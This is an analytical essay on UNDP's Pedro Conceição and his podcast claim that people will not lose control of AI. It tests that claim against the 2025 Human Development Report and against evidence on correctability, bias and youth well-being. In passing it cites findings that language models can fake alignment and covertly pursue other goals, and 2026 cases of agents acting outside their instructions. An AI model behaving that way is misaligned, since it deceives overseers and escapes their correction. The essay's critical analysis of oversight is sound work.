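Conceição spoke most fully about the dangers of AI to Dan Banik, a professor at the University of Oslo, in an episode of In Pursuit of Development released on 29 October 2025. Banik, who calls himself a huge fan of human development and calls Amartya Sen his mentor, was a friendly interviewer and rarely pressed Conceição on an answer. The published transcript has about 2,000 words for a 44-minute episode, far fewer than two people would speak in that time, so it must be condensed. It may leave out qualifications that Conceição made.

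### Whether AI is a runaway train

Banik asked whether people could still shape where AI was going or whether it was "a runaway train". According to the transcript from In Pursuit of Development, Conceição replied that his team wasn't worried about losing control of the technology "in the way some fear", and that the 2025 report explains why. He then described a new test for anaemia that uses a photograph of a fingernail instead of a blood sample. He finished by saying that if anything did run away, it would be because of choices people had made.

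The fingernail test doesn't help his case much, because few people fear losing control of a tool that looks at one picture and gives one result. They worry about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Conceição's own team draws this distinction in UNDP's 2025 report, writing that agents bring both greater opportunities and greater risks.

The phrase "in the way some fear" doesn't rule out other ways of losing control. Earlier in the episode, Banik said he knew Conceição was concerned about people losing control over AI's development, and Conceição didn't correct him. That concern is about society's power to steer the industry, and it fits his remark to UNU about not ceding agency to tech leaders. People can also lose control over their own lives, which UNDP asked about in its survey. In very high HDI countries, 45.4 percent of respondents felt they had a high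 level of choice and control, but only 32.1 percent expected to have it in five years, as AI became part of daily life. Elsewhere the figures hardly changed. So Conceição was probably dismissing only the narrower fear that people will no longer be able to direct, correct or stop AI systems.

His argument doesn't justify even that. He conflates the claim that people's choices cause the outcome with the claim that people can correct it afterwards. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, settlers chose to bring rabbits to Australia, and Australians have tried for well over a century to get rid of them without success. Conceição argued only for the first claim, but he needs the second to reassure anyone.

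### The explanation in the 2025 report

Conceição didn't name the passage he had in mind. One likely candidate is a short essay in the first chapter by Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna. The office printed it as a signed contribution, which it doesn't necessarily endorse. Jaeger argues that intelligence means working out which problems matter as well as solving them. Living things can do this because they have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, so some things are good for them and others bad. Even a bacterium has a reason to move toward sugar and away from a toxin. A chatbot has no life to lose and just pauses between queries, so nothing matters to it. Jaeger concludes that machines don't want to take over the world, and that if they ever took it over, it would be because people had instructed them to.

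Even if Jaeger is right about life, it doesn't follow that people can always stop a machine, because a process can do great harm without having any goals. Examples include a forest fire and a computer worm that copies itself across a network.

The last step, about instructions, is weaker still, and Conceição's team contradicts it elsewhere in the report. Developers train a modern AI model on examples instead of writing out what it will do, and it may acquire abilities nobody intended. The team also cites evidence that language models can fake agreement with human values and covertly pursue other goals. Jaeger would presumably object to the word "pursue", but developers would face the same problem in correcting such a model whatever the right word is.

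The unsigned essay that follows Jaeger's gives the office's own view of artificial general intelligence, a loose term for hypothetical AI that could handle a very wide range of tasks. The team imagines a limit at which machines do everything with almost no human effort, except the tasks that people value only when a person does them. Society decides which tasks those are, and could even decide that machines already do enough. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do. But the team is much less confident than Conceição was with Banik about where the technology goes after today's models, writing "Nobody knows".

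They then list several expert views. One, for which they cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, is that models may keep gaining capabilities until they pose many risks, potentially existential ones. The best reasons to take this seriously are doubts about the second claim, several of which appear in the report's second chapter. To correct an AI system, people first have to notice that it has gone wrong, but they can't tell how a large model will behave by reading its code, and its behaviour may change suddenly and silently as developers refine it. The team adds that AI is developing much faster than scientists and regulators can be expected to respond.

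In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents had acted outside their instructions. These cases don't contradict the first claim, since people chose to build and deploy the agents, but they are a reason for caution about the second. The companies found out and responded, so correction was still possible, but only after the agents had acted.

The best reply on Conceição's behalf is that people should prevent mistakes before an AI system acts. For example, an agent can't spend money from an account that nobody has connected it to. His team recommends starting with simpler tools, giving people time to check a decision before the system acts on it, and restricting AI that developers can't sufficiently align with human well-being. A company that followed all this advice would be much less likely to face unexpected harm.

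But following it has drawbacks. The team points out that the features that make AI risky, such as abilities nobody planned, also make it useful for augmentation, so each restriction gives up some of the benefit. A company that has people check every step will also be slower than a rival that doesn't. If safety depends on competing companies repeatedly accepting these disadvantages, that is a reason to worry about losing control. Conceição could have acknowledged this without changing his views on choice.

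### Normal technology and the time it allows

Another possible defence is that there will be time to fix mistakes. On the podcast, Conceição cited Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology to explain why productivity gains are slow to arrive. He said AI isn't "plug-and-play" and that organizations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. He didn't apply the idea to loss of control, but someone could argue that if AI takes effect over decades, people can spot problems while they are still small.

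The 2025 report cites a study that illustrates why adoption takes time. Advances in software that interprets images exposed 36 percent of private-sector jobs in the United States to automation, but using the software made economic sense for only 8 percent. People don't always wait for their organizations, though. In the 2023/24 school year, 60 percent of American principals and 40 percent of teachers used AI, while only 18 percent of school districts gave any guidance on it. Conceição seems unsure how much AI differs from earlier technologies. In the acknowledgements he describes it as in many ways like its predecessors, but says that it "felt at times different" because it can imitate things that are distinctively human.

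In the 13 months to November 2026, the best AI model's success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. This is compatible with the view of AI as normal technology, since models can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. But slow productivity growth wouldn't strongly confirm that view, because someone who expected a sudden change in 2028 would also have predicted slow growth in 2026.

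The normal technology argument is reasonable about jobs but gives little reassurance about control, because slow productivity growth doesn't give people more time to correct AI agents. Very large numbers of firms have to reorganize before national productivity changes, but one company with one badly supervised system might be enough to cause a serious failure. The time available to catch it depends on how fast models improve and how long people take to check them. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every six months, a safety review that took a year would finish when the newest models could handle tasks four times as long as the models under review could.

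### Decisions about life, liberty and justice

The risks Conceição did stress are ones people already face. He said hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce, were a reason for caution about handing decisions on life, liberty or justice entirely to AI. He said people should treat AI's answer as an input rather than let AI decide automatically.

This rule depends on the distinction he passed over when he answered the question about the runaway train. A person's judgement matters most where nobody can undo a mistake. His team's starkest example is a weapon that instantly and irrevocably decides whether someone is a combatant or a civilian. People would have chosen to build and deploy the weapon, but that choice could not reverse the death of a civilian it killed.

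Hallucinations are a weak basis for the rule, however, because error rates can fall. The report gives a hallucination rate of 37 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, down from 60 percent for GPT-4o, and both are now older models. If a later model made fewer mistakes than judges do, an argument based on mistakes would favour the model. The team's better argument is that AI can't bear responsibility, which doesn't depend on how accurate the models are. They also observe that software for bail decisions can't determine whether a particular defendant will flee. A judge can't either, but a defendant can ask a judge for reasons and hold the judge to them.

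The team discusses software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Even with a judge formally in charge, the estimate can become the decision without anyone intending it. The team notes that the judge's real freedom to disagree depends on law, norms and convenience. A judge with a crowded list may simply follow the score, and requiring a signature doesn't prevent this. To find out whether its judges were still deciding, a court would have to look at how often they overruled the software and whether they were right to.

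The rule also deals with decisions one at a time. An agent might take hundreds of steps that each look trivial, such as changing a setting or sending a message, and that together do harm. Conceição's team warns of the general danger that the effects of automated decisions can accumulate without human oversight. But a list of high-stakes decisions wouldn't catch this harm, because none of the steps would be on it.

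### Whose values the models reflect

Conceição next turned to bias and cited the comparison with the World Values Survey, in which ChatGPT came closest to people in very high HDI countries. Atari and colleagues, who made the comparison, calculated a correlation for each country. A correlation of 1 would mean that ChatGPT's answers rose and fell exactly in step with that country's, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The report's charts run from 0.60 to 0.90. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to score higher. ChatGPT's answers were consistent with those in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and differed from those in places such as Libya, Pakistan and Tunisia.

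Conceição summarized the result fairly, except that he spoke of large language models in general when the charts cover only ChatGPT. But income, schooling and health may have little direct effect on the result. The team's explanation is that places that got online early left more text for models to learn from, and those places were mostly rich. If so, a poor country could improve its position by putting more of its own writing online, long before its HDI caught up. A correlation of 0.60 is still fairly high, though that may be partly because people everywhere answer some of the questions in much the same way.

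He made an exception for science, mathematics and many health interventions, where he thinks culture matters less and the models are improving. Banik objected that context matters in health too, since a government with little money may sensibly pick its third-best option if that is the one it can carry out. Conceição agreed and said this was why people must stay involved. That conceded quite a lot, because a model could be right about medicine and still recommend a scan that no clinic within a day's travel can perform. A local nurse would see that problem at once, but comparing the model's values with those of the patient's country wouldn't reveal it.

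### Young people and the limits of individual choice

Conceição called the decline in young people's mental well-being "ugly". Well-being used to follow a U-shape over a lifetime, with the young and the old happier than the middle-aged. He said young people in many countries, especially young women and girls, now report sharp declines, while AI-powered digital technologies have spread. He said the causes and remedies are debated, but that AI-enabled platforms are "part of the story".

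The report has more evidence for the decline than for its cause. In a global survey of internet users, 45 percent of people aged 18 to 24 were struggling with their mental well-being badly enough to affect how they functioned. Nearly 70 percent of the young women who got their first smartphone at five or six reported distress or struggling, compared with 51 percent of those who got one at 13. But the samples weren't representative, and families who give a five-year-old a phone probably differ from other families in many ways. Young people who already have mental health problems also use their phones more. The team mentions other possible causes, including the pandemic, less free play and a greater willingness to report mental illness, and finds little evidence of a similar change in Africa. Conceição was right to call the causes debated, but he probably should have said no more about them.

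The AI involved is mostly recommender systems, which pick what a user sees next. They are much simpler than the agents that people fear losing control of, but they are a useful test of the claim that AI's effects are a matter of choice. According to the report, many people would rather live in a world without certain social media platforms, yet they keep using them for fear of missing out. This results from everyone's choices, and no single user can correct it. A teenager who leaves alone loses touch with her friends, but she might lose very little if they all left together.

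A government could set an age limit, for instance. Conceição told Banik that people with internet access in low HDI countries use social media much more intensively than the global average, and he wanted development agencies to act before the problem became universal. Acting early is sensible even if the platforms are only a small part of the cause, provided the measures are cheap and don't also cut young people off from what they learn online.

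### From AI to nature, December 2026

Conceição tries to influence such choices through his office's report. He told Banik that it typically gets 500,000 to 600,000 downloads and online views a year, and that his staff also track citations in government budgets and national development plans. The office's next report, *Thriving Together*, is about people and nature. UNDP introduced it in a press release of 1 December 2026, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, three days before its launch in Bonn. The release doesn't mention AI, but Conceição makes much the same case in it that he had made about AI. He says that the pursuit of progress has often made people destroyers of nature but that "they don't have to be so", and he wants to empower people where others would constrain them.

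In the new figures, the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its average yearly rise between 1999 and 2019. At the current pace, the world would reach the "very high" threshold around 2060. Steiner based his May 2025 warning of a delay of decades on a single projected year, and another weak year now supports it. The revival that UNDP had hoped AI might bring has not yet appeared in the figures, but they can't show that AI has failed to help, because the index would register any benefit late.

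The new report also has evidence on whether people can correct a course they dislike. Just after the COP31 climate talks ended without consensus, UNDP's current Administrator, Alexander De Croo, said that almost 70 percent of people would work together on climate goals, but that many don't expect the same of others. The AI report similarly cites a survey of 62 countries in which 72 percent of people supported policies to address climate change, while progress remained slow. So most people can want a change and still not get it. UNDP suggests that recognizing how many others share their concern could help people act together to protect nature. That might work when millions of people are each waiting for others to act, but it would do less for AI, where a few companies make many of the decisions and don't need most people to agree.
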